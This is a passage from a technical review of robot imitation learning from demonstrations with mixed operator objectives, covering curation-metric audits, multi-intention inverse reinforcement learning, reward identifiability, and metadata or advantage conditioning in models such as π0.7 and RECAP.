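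If the fast operator recorded first in the vase example, the policies would agree on going straight past the vase at the point where the two operators' paths separate, so the careful operator would see a red indicator there. Farther from the fast operator's path, the policies would probably disagree, and every action would count as compatible. But just over 0.6 seconds of fully incompatible actions would be enough to reject a 12-second demonstration, so the careful operator would be learning from the feedback to pass close to the vase.

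Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their biggest assumption is that the first operator's preferences are the ones to follow. If that person poured cereal before milk, the system would guide everyone else to do the same.

### Scores tested on known defects

Even when the objective is clear, a score can miss the demonstrations that harm a policy. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested this by planting defects in demonstrations from a scripted controller that almost always succeeded. One test used mild defects: shaky movements, a tremor, a recording cut to half its length, or a detour that retraced part of the path. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. In both tests, 40% of the demonstrations were defective.

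The mild defects were fairly easy to deal with. Policies trained on unfiltered data succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 71% after the best filter and 72% on clean data, although results varied widely between training runs. One score, however, consistently ranked the noisy demonstrations above the clean ones because it counted varied actions as a sign of quality.

The early release was harder to correct for. None of the scores based only on actions improved the policy, and the smoothness score usually ranked demonstrations with the early release above clean ones.

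*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) repeated the early-release test in a more realistic simulator, with the defect in 64 of 80 demonstrations. The table compares the two audits. Detection is the chance that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Success is the percentage of attempts in which the trained policy completed the task.

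| Score used to filter | Detection, first audit | Success, first audit | Detection, second audit | Success, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 36.0 | – | 3.3 |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3 | 0.45 | 63.3 |
| Unusual actions (isolation forest) | 0.54 | 35.3 | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| Match to average path | 0.76 | 37.3 | 0.64 | 90.0 |
| Distance to similar demonstrations | 0.86 | 48.0 | 0.71 | 58.9 |
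| Time of gripper release | – | – | 0.80 | 13.3 |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 62.7 | – | 93.3 |

In the second audit, the best detector produced one of the worst policies. Bedi explains that the detector kept defective demonstrations in which the release came a little later than in the others. Those ranked well but still taught the policy to drop the bowl.

The second audit's results need some caution, however. Each filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, and only 16 of the 80 were clean, so even a perfect ranking would have left at least 44 defective ones. Yet one filtered set gave 90% success, while the full set gave 3.3%. The policy may have been close to a tipping point, where removing a few particular demonstrations changed the outcome. Each filter was also tested with only three training runs, and for the score based on similar demonstrations, success varied between runs by about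 42 percentage points. Both audits support Bedi's advice to judge a filter by the policy it produces, but they don't establish which filter is best.

The second audit also shows that a score can appear to work for the wrong reason. In failed demonstrations, the arm dropped the bowl and kept moving until the 500-step limit, while successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps. Five scores separated the failures from the successes perfectly, but they no longer did so once Bedi cut every recording to the same length.

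The first audit's main failure would also affect a filter meant to protect the vase. The same commands can move an arm past a vase or across an empty table, so a score based only on the actions would be the same whether or not the pass was dangerous.

### Useful parts of bad episodes

Most of these filters keep or discard whole demonstrations, but a demonstration can contain both a mistake and a good recovery from it. This trade-off mattered in the Real-world Embodied AI Learning (REAL-I) Challenge, held at the ICRA robotics conference in 2026, because teams had to use a fixed set of demonstrations. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how three teams dealt with it.

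The winning team had only about a hundred demonstrations from the site of the final. It discarded the shortest 5%, many of which were incomplete, and the longest 5%, many of which contained hesitation or inefficient movement. Some of the long ones might have contained useful recoveries, but the team judged these too rare to make up for the mistakes that came before them. It used the discarded demonstrations to choose which version of the trained policy to submit.

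The runner-up did no filtering and scored 69.1 points, compared with the winner's 71.0. The teams also used different models and training schedules, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of filtering alone.

A third team did the opposite with long recordings. In its parcel-scanning task, some parcels had to be turned over before scanning, which took extra time. The team selected demonstrations longer than the median, looked for the extra gripper movements involved in turning a parcel, checked the results by hand and gave those demonstrations double weight. Discarding the longest recordings could have removed the turning behaviour that these parcels needed.

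Suppose an operator drifts too close to the vase, notices, backs away and finishes safely. A clearance filter would discard the recording, which may be the only one that shows how to get out of that position. Keeping all of it would teach the policy to drift. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest selecting segments, so that training can include the retreat and leave out the drift. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may discard good sections of poor demonstrations. Discarding demonstrations can also be wasteful when their written instructions are wrong. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026), correcting the instructions led to 90.0% success on a real robot, compared with 78.8% after removing the affected demonstrations.

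Several recent methods select segments by estimating progress. *WARP-RM* (2026) trains a model to estimate how far each part of a recording advances the task, then uses the estimates to drop or reweight action chunks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes two systems, HELP and ARS, that use progress estimates to keep useful segments even from failed attempts. However, finer selection does not always help. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested filters that used a different score for each phase of a task and found that they were not the best approach on any of three tasks.

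A progress score also has an objective built into it. In the corridor example, inspecting a cell doesn't move the robot forward, so a simple progress filter would delete the careful operator's inspections as idle time. The only remaining examples of what to do before the view is clear would be the fast operator's, in which the robot always advances. The policy would then behave exactly like the fast operator, even though half of the original demonstrations were careful.

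## Inferring the hidden objective from behaviour alone

Somebody has to choose an objective before recordings can be filtered by it. Researchers have developed several methods that instead aim to infer each operator's objective from the recordings, without collecting new labels. These methods can often separate recordings into consistent styles. Finding out why an operator used a style is harder, and no method can do it from movement alone without assuming something about how people turn their aims into actions.

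### Finding a reward that explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that would make observed behaviour a sensible choice. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the behaviour has to be found. Ng and Russell (2000) assumed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the observed behaviour was optimal. Many later methods assume only that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

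In the vase example, the unknown part of the reward is λ, the penalty for a collision. As before, a close pass costs 6 + 0.04λ seconds and a wide one costs 12 + 0.01λ. A common model of an imperfectly consistent operator is then

P(wide) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (6 − 0.03λ)))

where 6 − 0.03λ is the extra cost of passing wide and β measures how consistently the operator picks the cheaper route. If β is 0.5 and the operator passes wide nine times out of ten, the value of λ that makes these choices most likely is about 346.

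Once the robot has a reward, it can use it to plan behaviour that nobody recorded. In the corridor example, a robot that knew λ was 200 would creep through each cell, which neither operator did. But to plan, the robot needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, or a simulator to practise in.

The simple form of the method fails on mixed-objective data. If half of the pooled recordings pass close and half pass wide, the best single value of λ is exactly 200, whatever β is. A person with that value would be indifferent between the routes, although both operators may have had strong preferences.

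### Several intentions in one dataset

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) allow each recording to have one of several rewards. Their example is a driver who tries to reach a shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. They note that much earlier work on learning from several experts assumed the experts wanted the same thing and differed only in reliability.

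Their program has to find both the groups of recordings and the reward for each group. It starts with random guesses and alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates how likely each recording is to belong to each cluster:

P(cluster j | recording) ∝ ρⱼ × Π (over steps t) πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ρⱼ is the cluster's current share of the recordings, and πⱼ is the behaviour that the cluster's reward would produce. In the second step, the program refits each cluster's reward, weighting each recording by its probability of belonging to that cluster.

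Suppose each recording includes three vases, and the robot passes close to all three in half of the recordings and wide of all three in the other half. The program starts with λ = 150 for one cluster and λ = 250 for the other, with β fixed at 0.5. One wide pass then has a probability of 32% in the first cluster and 68% in the second. Three wide passes cube the ratio between these probabilities, so the program assigns the wide recordings to the second cluster with 90% probability. Refitting changes the λ values to 50 and 350, which raises that probability to 99.9% at the next assignment. With only one vase per recording, the program would never move from its starting guesses, because a single choice doesn't show whether an operator is consistent.

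Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use one further recording of the wanted behaviour to decide what the robot should do. The program calculates the probability that this recording belongs to each cluster, averages the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and plans for the average. In the corridor, suppose the probabilities are 60% that λ is 50 and 40% that λ is 1,000. The average λ is then 430, and creeping has the lowest cost at 4.58, compared with 4.86 for always inspecting and 9.6 for always advancing.

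Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven ways of fitting the reward. For a single simulated expert on a grid of 256 cells, their method earned the most reward once it had 30 or more recordings. They then tested the clustering in a grid with puddles and in a simple highway simulator. The demonstrators' aims vary in both of these settings, unlike in most of the evidence on robot arms, but the tasks are far simpler than controlling an arm from camera images.

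A later version, *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), estimates the number of intentions from the data instead of requiring it in advance. Another, *LiMIIRL* (2021), groups similar recordings before the alternation begins, which helps it avoid poor solutions. Snoswell, Singh and Ye prove in that paper that this starting point is already close to the best set of rewards if the styles are far enough apart.

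All of these methods need an assumption about how reward relates to behaviour. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) states the usual one, which is that each demonstration follows a nearly optimal policy for one of the rewards, apart from random variation. A beginner who is always slow doesn't fit this assumption. The program would probably infer a reward for moving slowly from the beginner's recordings, and so treat a lack of skill as an intention.

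### Style codes without names

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) separates the styles without estimating any rewards. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy acts in a simulator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrators'. Training changes the policy until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two.

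InfoGAIL also gives the policy a code, such as 0 or 1, which the program draws at random before each attempt and keeps fixed throughout. A third network predicts the code from what the policy observes and does, and the policy receives extra reward when the prediction is right. This reward trains the policy to behave differently under each code, while the discriminator keeps each behaviour close to the demonstrations.

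In one test, people recorded 80 demonstrations of a simulated car overtaking another on the left or the right. Without labels, the third network sorted 81.9% of the demonstrated steps correctly, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for the better of two classifiers trained with labels. Plain GAIL didn't separate the two styles, and its car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li, Song and Ermon attribute this to a discriminator that scores individual steps, so the policy never has to match a whole demonstration.

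The code values are arbitrary, so 0 could mean passing on the left after one training run and on the right after the next. Somebody has to watch the robot under each code to learn what it means. This is much less work than labelling every demonstration, but it only shows what the robot does. Overtaking was acceptable on either side, so the test involved different strategies, not different objectives. The team also added a small reward for every step the car survived, an objective they chose by hand.

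The codes might not capture the difference that the robot's owner cares about. If operators passed the vase on different sides as well as at different distances, two codes could separate left from right and leave close and wide passes mixed. Li and colleagues also set the frequency of each code before training, and these frequencies might not match the mix of behaviours in the demonstrations. If the two codes are equally common but only 10% of the demonstrations are careful, a policy that matches the data overall can be careful in at most 20% of its runs under either code.

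### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, a basic difficulty that Ng and Russell identified and call degeneracy. One such reward is zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be the person's real reward.

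The vase example has the same problem. Any λ above 200 makes the wide pass the better choice, so an operator who always passes wide might value the vase at 250 seconds or 25,000. When the operator is less consistent, the estimate depends on β. Nine wide passes in ten give λ = 346 if β is 0.5, but λ = 932 if β is 0.1.

The clustering program's second refit moves the two values of λ from 50 and 350 to −250 and 650. A negative λ means that the fast operator would give up time to hit the vase. The refit produces this value because someone who wanted a collision would choose the close pass even more reliably than someone in a hurry. The program has sorted the recordings correctly but still produced an absurd explanation of one group. An engineer could forbid negative values, but that restriction relies on knowledge about people and vases that the recordings don't contain.

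More data of the same kind don't help, because several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if demonstrators randomise their choices in a known way, observing them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For example, suppose a second table is so crowded that the wide route takes 30 seconds, with the same risks as before. A consistent operator who still goes wide must have λ above 800, and one who switches to the close pass must have λ between 200 and 800.

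### Aims or mistakes

That argument works only if the operator is good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how good the person is. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R, and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and errors. An observer who sees only the behaviour π has to find a pair with

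p(R) = π

For any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, so without assumptions about the planner, the behaviour can't rule out any reward. Whatever policy the robot then adopts, there is a possible reward for which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three of the simplest explanations of the operator who passes wide are that the operator

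- wants nothing and just moves that way;
- wants each of those movements for its own sake;
- hates each of those movements and always does the most hated thing.

A demonstrator's behaviour can be explained by pairing a goal with a way of planning for it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that some of these pairs need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. It also proves that reversing both the goal and the planning leaves a pair's complexity almost unchanged. A careful operator who plans well is therefore about as simple an explanation as a vandal who wants to break a vase and plans exactly wrongly.

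The proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the strange ones. People usually agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, and that a machine would need some of those assumptions too.

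An engineer can easily dismiss the vandal. Ordinary differences in skill cause more trouble, because they produce two explanations that are both believable.

### One slow pass, two explanations

Suppose one operator's recordings show the arm taking 12 seconds to pass wide of the vase, with a 1% chance of a collision. They could have come from a cautious expert who can pass close in 6 seconds with a 4% risk but prefers not to. In that case, λ must be above 200.

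A hurried novice could have made the same recordings. Suppose the novice keeps having to correct the arm, so that a close pass would take 11 seconds and have a 10% chance of a collision. Its cost would be 11 + 0.1λ, compared with 12 + 0.01λ for the wide pass. The wide pass has the lower cost whenever λ is above about 11, so even a novice who cares mainly about speed, with λ = 50, would choose it.

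The robot can control the arm as well as the expert can. The table shows how many seconds each route takes the robot.

| Who made the recordings | Robot passes close | Robot passes wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert, λ = 1,000 | 46 | 22 |
| Hurried novice, λ = 50 | 8 | 12.5 |

If the operator was a cautious expert, the robot should take the wide route, and an engineer should remove any shortcuts from the data. If the operator was a hurried novice, the robot should take the close route, which the novice wanted but couldn't manage. An engineer who mistakes the expert's caution for clumsiness and corrects it makes collisions four times as likely. Preserving the novice's clumsiness in the belief that it was caution doubles the time, though the novice wanted speed.

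A recording on an empty table might distinguish the expert from the novice, whereas more recordings of the same pass wouldn't, since both people would keep producing it. The expert should speed up when there is nothing to hit, while the novice would probably still be slow. But this test assumes the novice is equally clumsy in both settings, and a nervous beginner might also relax and speed up once the vase is gone. The engineer also has to know that the same person made both recordings, and the version of DROID prepared for training doesn't include that information.

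### Inferring what an imperfect teacher meant

Two recent methods make progress by assuming part of the answer. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all the teachers are trying to convey the same policy and that each recorded action is close to the one its teacher intended. Around every recorded action, their method, Counter-BC, places a set of alternatives within a distance Δ. The policy then minimises

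loss = − Σ (over recorded steps) Σ (over alternatives a′) w(a′) log π(a′ | s)

The weight w(a′) is the policy's current probability of a′, rescaled so that the weights in each set add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses any one action in the set, whether or not it is the recorded one. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations, training favours a simple pattern that selects an action from every set. If Δ is 0, the method is ordinary cloning. If Δ is very large, any confident policy minimises the loss, even one that ignores the demonstrations.

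Sagheb and Losey had 20 people control a simulated car at an intersection, balance a pole on a cart and drive round a track. They also used the 300 Can demonstrations from robomimic's six operators. The table gives Counter-BC's average improvement over each alternative, as a percentage of the alternative's score.

| Alternative | Intersection | Pole | Track | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10 | 39 | 2,370 | 21 |
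| Recurrent cloning | 8 | 51 | 276 | 15 |
| Cloning that favours common actions | 9 | 38 | 563 | 11 |
| Cloning weighted by estimated expertise | 144 | 129 | 1,179 | 13 |

The very large figures for the track suggest that the other policies made very little progress there, so the 11% to 21% on Can is a better guide to what the method might add for a robot arm. All the policies also modelled the next action as a single bell curve, so the results don't cover the mixtures and diffusion models that cope best with varied demonstrations.

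The same 20 people each played air hockey for two minutes using a real robot arm. The team trained every method 50 times on between 10 and 160 seconds of this data. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than the three alternatives tested and needed less time per hit. The arm trained with Counter-BC didn't travel significantly less per hit than the one trained with expertise weights, which tended to stay near its starting position and miss.

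The participants differed in skill, timing and style, but they all had the same task. When demonstrators have different aims, the method can bring back the averaging it was meant to avoid. Suppose two operators move at 40 and 10 cm per second in the same situation, and the program scales these speeds to 1 and 0.25. With Δ = 0.4, the value used in most of the experiments, the fast operator's set runs from 0.6 to 1 and the slow operator's extends up to 0.65. Training should therefore favour speeds between 24 and 26 cm per second, which the method treats as speeds both operators might have meant. At 25 cm per second, the arm in the earlier braking example needs just over 6 cm to stop, which is too much if the slow operator was working 2 cm from the vase.

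Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that Counter-BC is limited when demonstrators have different goals. They expect it to settle on one of those goals, and they suggest separating the data by intent first.

### Inferring who is the expert

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for much larger mistakes. They assume that every demonstrator's data mix steps from the same two policies, one optimal and one worse. Demonstrators differ only in α, the share of their steps that come from the optimal policy. The method, LEOS-IL, requires each step to be labelled with who recorded it, but doesn't require anyone's α.

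The program first trains a classifier to guess who recorded each step. Suppose two demonstrators recorded the same number of steps, and the optimal policy produced 90% of the first demonstrator's steps (α = 0.9) and 10% of the second's (α = 0.1). A step from the optimal policy has a 90% chance of coming from the first demonstrator, while a step from the worse policy has a 10% chance. Guesses about who recorded a step are therefore evidence of which policy produced it. Since α is unknown, the program starts with random values, uses them to score every step, calculates the share of each demonstrator's steps that score above 0.5, and repeats with those shares as the new values. If everyone ends up with nearly the same α, it starts again.

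The robot then practises in a simulator, using the scores as its reward, while the program keeps correcting them. The main experiments used four simulated bodies that had to learn to move. Each body had six artificial demonstrators, with α between 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives the average reward.

| Body | Best rival method | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
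| HalfCheetah | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

LEOS-IL did about as well as a method given labels for the optimal steps. In a harder test, where α ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL still beat every rival except the method given the labels, which did better on three of the four bodies. Of the steps LEOS-IL labelled optimal, only 43% to 79% really were before the practice stage, compared with 88% to nearly 100% afterwards.

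Pan, Lu and colleagues made these demonstrations without human operators, by mixing steps from a fully trained policy with steps from an early version of it. The data therefore fit the method's assumptions exactly, but human operators are unlikely to all make the same kind of mistake.

Assuming one optimal policy also rules out the possibility that operators have different aims. If the program received recordings from the fast operator and the careful one, it could probably separate them well, since their steps differ nearly everywhere except at the start. It would then treat one operator as the expert and the other as incompetent, and train the robot to avoid everything distinctive about the operator it judged incompetent.

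The program can't identify which operator should count as the expert, even when there is a right answer, because swapping the labels "optimal" and "worse" fits the data equally well. Pan, Lu and colleagues therefore have an expert check the labels on five steps, and find that checking one step works about as well. When the demonstrators differ only in skill, any competent person would give the same answer. In the vase example, the fast operator would approve a step of the close pass and the careful operator would reject it, so the choice of who checks the label would determine whether the robot passes close to the vase.

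## Labelling demonstrations with how they were done

Anyone watching the two operators pass the vase could describe how each moved without knowing why. Metadata conditioning uses such descriptions. Engineers label each training episode with properties such as speed or quality, and the policy receives these labels along with the camera images and the instruction. When the robot is working, they supply the labels for the behaviour they want. The policy can learn from all the demonstrations, including weak ones that a filter would discard, and still reproduce only one kind.

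### What a label removes

If m is the label, the best cloned policy without memory is

π(a | s, m) = Σ (over z) P(z | s, m) × π_z(a | s)

This is the earlier mixture of operators, but the weights now depend on the label m. If m identifies the hidden objective z, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the policy for that label is π_z(a | s).

In the corridor of ten cells, the length of each recording would be enough as a label. The fast operator always takes 10 steps to cross, while the careful operator takes at least 20 and averages 40. The policy advances at once in every cell if the engineer asks for 10 steps, and inspects until the view is clear if the engineer asks for 40.

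A coarse label leaves some or all of the mixture in place. If every recording is labelled "good", the label doesn't change the weights. Outcome labels can be almost as uninformative. Suppose each operator records 50 passes of the vase, and the labels record only whether the arm hit it. On average, 48 of the fast operator's passes and 49.5 of the careful operator's would be labelled "no collision". A policy given the label "no collision" would still mix the two operators almost evenly and would hit the vase in 2.48% of its runs, compared with 2.5% without the label.

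### The labels in π0.7

π0.7, a VLA with about five billion parameters, came out in April 2026. Its training data include failed demonstrations and attempts by earlier models. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, argue that naive training on such varied data would average different ways of acting. They therefore add three labels to the text that accompanies each training example.

| Label | What it records | What the engineers request |
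|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the whole episode, to the nearest 500 time steps | The 15th percentile of lengths for the task |
| Quality | A person's rating of the episode, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this part of the episode | No mistake |

A program can calculate the speed label, but people have to supply the other two. The model also trains with more detailed instructions and with images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

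During training, the program leaves out all three labels in 15% of examples and also drops each label individually with 5% probability, so the model learns to work with any subset of them. If these choices are independent, the model sees all three labels about 73% of the time.

Dropping labels also lets engineers exaggerate their effect when the robot is working, by comparing the model's predictions with and without them. This is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. In terms of probabilities, the robot chooses actions in proportion to

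π(a | o, m) × [π(a | o, m) / π(a | o)]^β

where o now includes the instruction. Suppose the model would grasp an object gently half the time without labels and 60% of the time with them. With β = 1.7, one of the values that Ai and colleagues use, the robot would grasp gently about 75% of the time.

The speed label is too coarse for the vase example. Most of the robots run at 50 steps per second, so the fast pass of 6 seconds takes 300 steps and the careful pass of 12 seconds takes 600. Both round to 500, so the label would not separate them. Bins this wide make more sense for folding laundry, which takes minutes.

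Finer bins would raise a different problem, because the robot is normally asked for a fast episode. If the fast operator recorded more than 15% of the demonstrations, the 15th percentile would be 6 seconds and the robot would pass close. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often have fewer mistakes, which is plausible when slow operators are fumbling, but the careful operator is slow on purpose.

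### Laundry with and without labels

To test whether labels help with data of mixed quality, Ai and colleagues used human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by speed and fold quality, then formed four sets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. On each set they trained two models from scratch, one with the labels and one without.

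Without metadata, a larger set could make the model worse because the added demonstrations were of lower quality, whereas performance kept improving as the set grew when metadata was included. The paper presents these results in a graph without giving the numbers. With one model per condition, it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is still more informative than most, because the models in each pair were trained on the same demonstrations and differed only in the labels. The demonstrations varied in speed and quality. Some operators may have cared more about a neat fold and others about finishing quickly, but nobody assigned them those aims, and the ranking combined speed and quality.

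In another test, the full model outperformed a version without metadata on every task tried, including making espresso and building boxes. The difference was largest in throughput, the number of successes per hour. A version trained without the earlier models' attempts also did worse. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), training on poor attempts would ordinarily risk teaching poor actions, but labelling them as low quality or slow makes them usable.

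Detailed text may also help against distribution bias. In the training data for clearing a table, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than two earlier models. Other training data showed food being moved only from a fridge to a microwave. π0.7 also did better at reversing this task, but it needed generated images of the goal. These tests used instructions about what to do, so they don't show whether a speed or quality label can overcome an equally strong pattern in the data.

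### Labels from a learned value function

People had to rate the quality of π0.7's training episodes. An earlier method from the same company, RECAP, instead calculates a label for each action from how well the attempt was going. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, start with a simple reward. Every time step costs 1, a success at the end costs nothing more, and a failure costs a large constant, C_fail. They train a value function V to predict the total reward still to come from what the robot observes. The advantage of an action is then

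A = reward over the next N steps + V(after those steps) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot will need 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. The training text includes "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action, and engineers request the positive kind when the robot is in use.

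To specialise in a task, the policy first trains on human demonstrations, all labelled positive. This stage is ordinary cloning, so the policy still copies any mixture of aims among the demonstrators. The robot then practises, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct the robot. The team retrains the value function and the policy on everything collected so far, always labelling the expert's corrections positive.

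Practice with RECAP more than doubled throughput on folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached about 90% or more on all the tasks except varied laundry. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

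Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with a method that reweights actions by their advantage, using the same data for T-shirts and shorts. With reweighting, the robot had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. They point out that reweighting discards or heavily discounts much of the data, whereas conditioning uses all of it.

π0.7 later trained on the attempts that RECAP had produced, with metadata attached. According to Physical Intelligence, this single model matched the specialists' success rates and sometimes exceeded their throughput. So labels can combine the behaviour of several trained policies in one model, at least when everyone agrees on what counts as better.

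RECAP's reward has the same form as the cost in the vase example. If people count a broken vase as a failure, C_fail plays the role of λ. Suppose half of the attempts pass close and half pass wide. In seconds, the advantage of each choice is

close pass: 3 − 0.015λ

wide pass: −3 + 0.015λ

If the threshold is zero, the close pass gets the positive label with λ = 50, because it is 2.25 seconds better than expected. With λ = 1,000 it is 12 seconds worse than expected, so the wide pass gets the label instead. If success means only that the box arrives, λ is effectively zero and the close pass gets the label.

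Whoever defines failure and chooses C_fail therefore sets the trade-off for every user. An owner with a different λ can't request it later, because the policy was trained only with the labels "positive" and "negative". Amin and colleagues had raters judge several aspects of quality, but merged the ratings into one success label. According to *ALIGN* (2026), a later paper on conditioning policies with advantages, another system, χ0, also reduces its estimated advantages to a binary label.

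### Smaller effects in controlled comparisons

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found no such gain from labels like RECAP's. Their policy controlled a low-cost robot arm that had to move a chess king between two named squares. They trained it in simulation on 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert with human-like variation, then added 1,000 of the policy's own attempts, about a third of which had succeeded. They tested each policy in 1,000 trials.

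| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning, demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Cloning with successful attempts added | 32.9% |
| Advantage labels from a value function | 30.0% |
| The same, with separate data for training and labelling | 31.3% |
| Positive label for success, negative for failure | 29.8% |

The uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way, so none of the methods clearly beat plain cloning. The policy did use its labels, since the version in the last row succeeded in 30% of trials when asked for positive actions, 26% without a label and 24% when asked for negative ones. Moderate guidance gave 31%, but stronger guidance lowered success to 23%. The labels seem to have kept the failed attempts from harming the policy, without helping it learn anything useful from them.

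The value function may have been part of the problem. A large one memorised its training episodes. A smaller one worked better but still gave positive labels to 48% of the moments in failed attempts, compared with 72% in successful ones. But labels based on the known outcomes did no better, so the value function can't be the only cause.

This result is a useful warning, but it doesn't refute RECAP. Kripner and Straka tested one task with one training run per setting, and they left out the original method's initial training with advantage labels and its corrections from people. In a separate test, an automatic coach made the corrections instead. This raised success from 30% to 35% on harder moves, but on easier ones success was 46%, compared with 50% for plain cloning.

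Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared conditioning with filtering and reweighting on the same 5,000 human demonstrations in simulation. Their program scored each demonstration's quality as the share of moments at which the next ten frames made progress towards the goal. For conditioning, the team sorted the demonstrations into five equal groups by score and added the group number to the instruction, so "Quality: 5" marked the best. They fine-tuned each model on 24 new tasks and tested it 50 times on each task.

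| Model | Plain cloning | With quality labels | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.42% | 58.00% | 1.02% |
| SmolVLA | 5.08% | 8.83% | 73.77% |
| X-VLA | 25.75% | 27.83% | 8.09% |

SmolVLA's relative gain is large because it started very low, and the absolute gain is less than 4 percentage points. When the team repeated the training with three random seeds per model, the average gain was positive for all three models but varied widely. Conditioning beat plain cloning in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. For X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning under every scoring rule tested. On a real robot, conditioning succeeded in 78 of 240 attempts and plain cloning in 76.

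The strongest evidence for quality labels thus comes from the developers with the most varied data and the largest models, but their comparisons are the least controlled. All of these studies also judged policies by whether they finished the task or how quickly they finished it.

### Keeping control on a new task

Labelling takes effort, so a company may have labels for only some tasks. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot that follows requests on labelled tasks can still do so after learning a new task from unlabelled demonstrations. The requests were about how to do the task, such as grasping an object high or low, or taking a narrow or wide detour around an obstacle.

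Their method first trains one model on the labelled tasks, both to act on a request such as "grasp low" and to answer questions about a recording, such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high. The team then freezes a copy of the part that answers questions, the recogniser, and uses it to label the new demonstrations. Finally, the team trains the policy on the new task with those labels.

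The table compares ways of learning two new tasks in simulation. "Following" is the percentage of attempts that matched the request. Since each request had two options, a policy that ignored the request would score about 50%.

| Training on the new task | Success, placement | Following, placement | Success, grasp height | Following, grasp height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
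| Without labels | 69 | 52 | 95 | 50 |
| With shuffled labels | 66 | 50 | 92 | 55 |
| With the recogniser's labels | 86 | 83 | 95 | 90 |
| With true labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Fine-tuning on unlabelled demonstrations removed almost all the control the policy already had. The new demonstrations contained both styles in equal numbers but no requests, so the policy could fit them by mixing the styles again. Anyone who adapts a model such as π0.7 with ordinary recordings faces this risk, although Hong and colleagues tested a different model.

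In a harder test, the robot received two requests at once, one for the height to release an object from and one for where to put it. Fine-tuned with the recogniser's labels, it followed both requests in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 42.5% when the same starting model was fine-tuned without labels. Both policies completed the task 90.6% of the time, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the difference.

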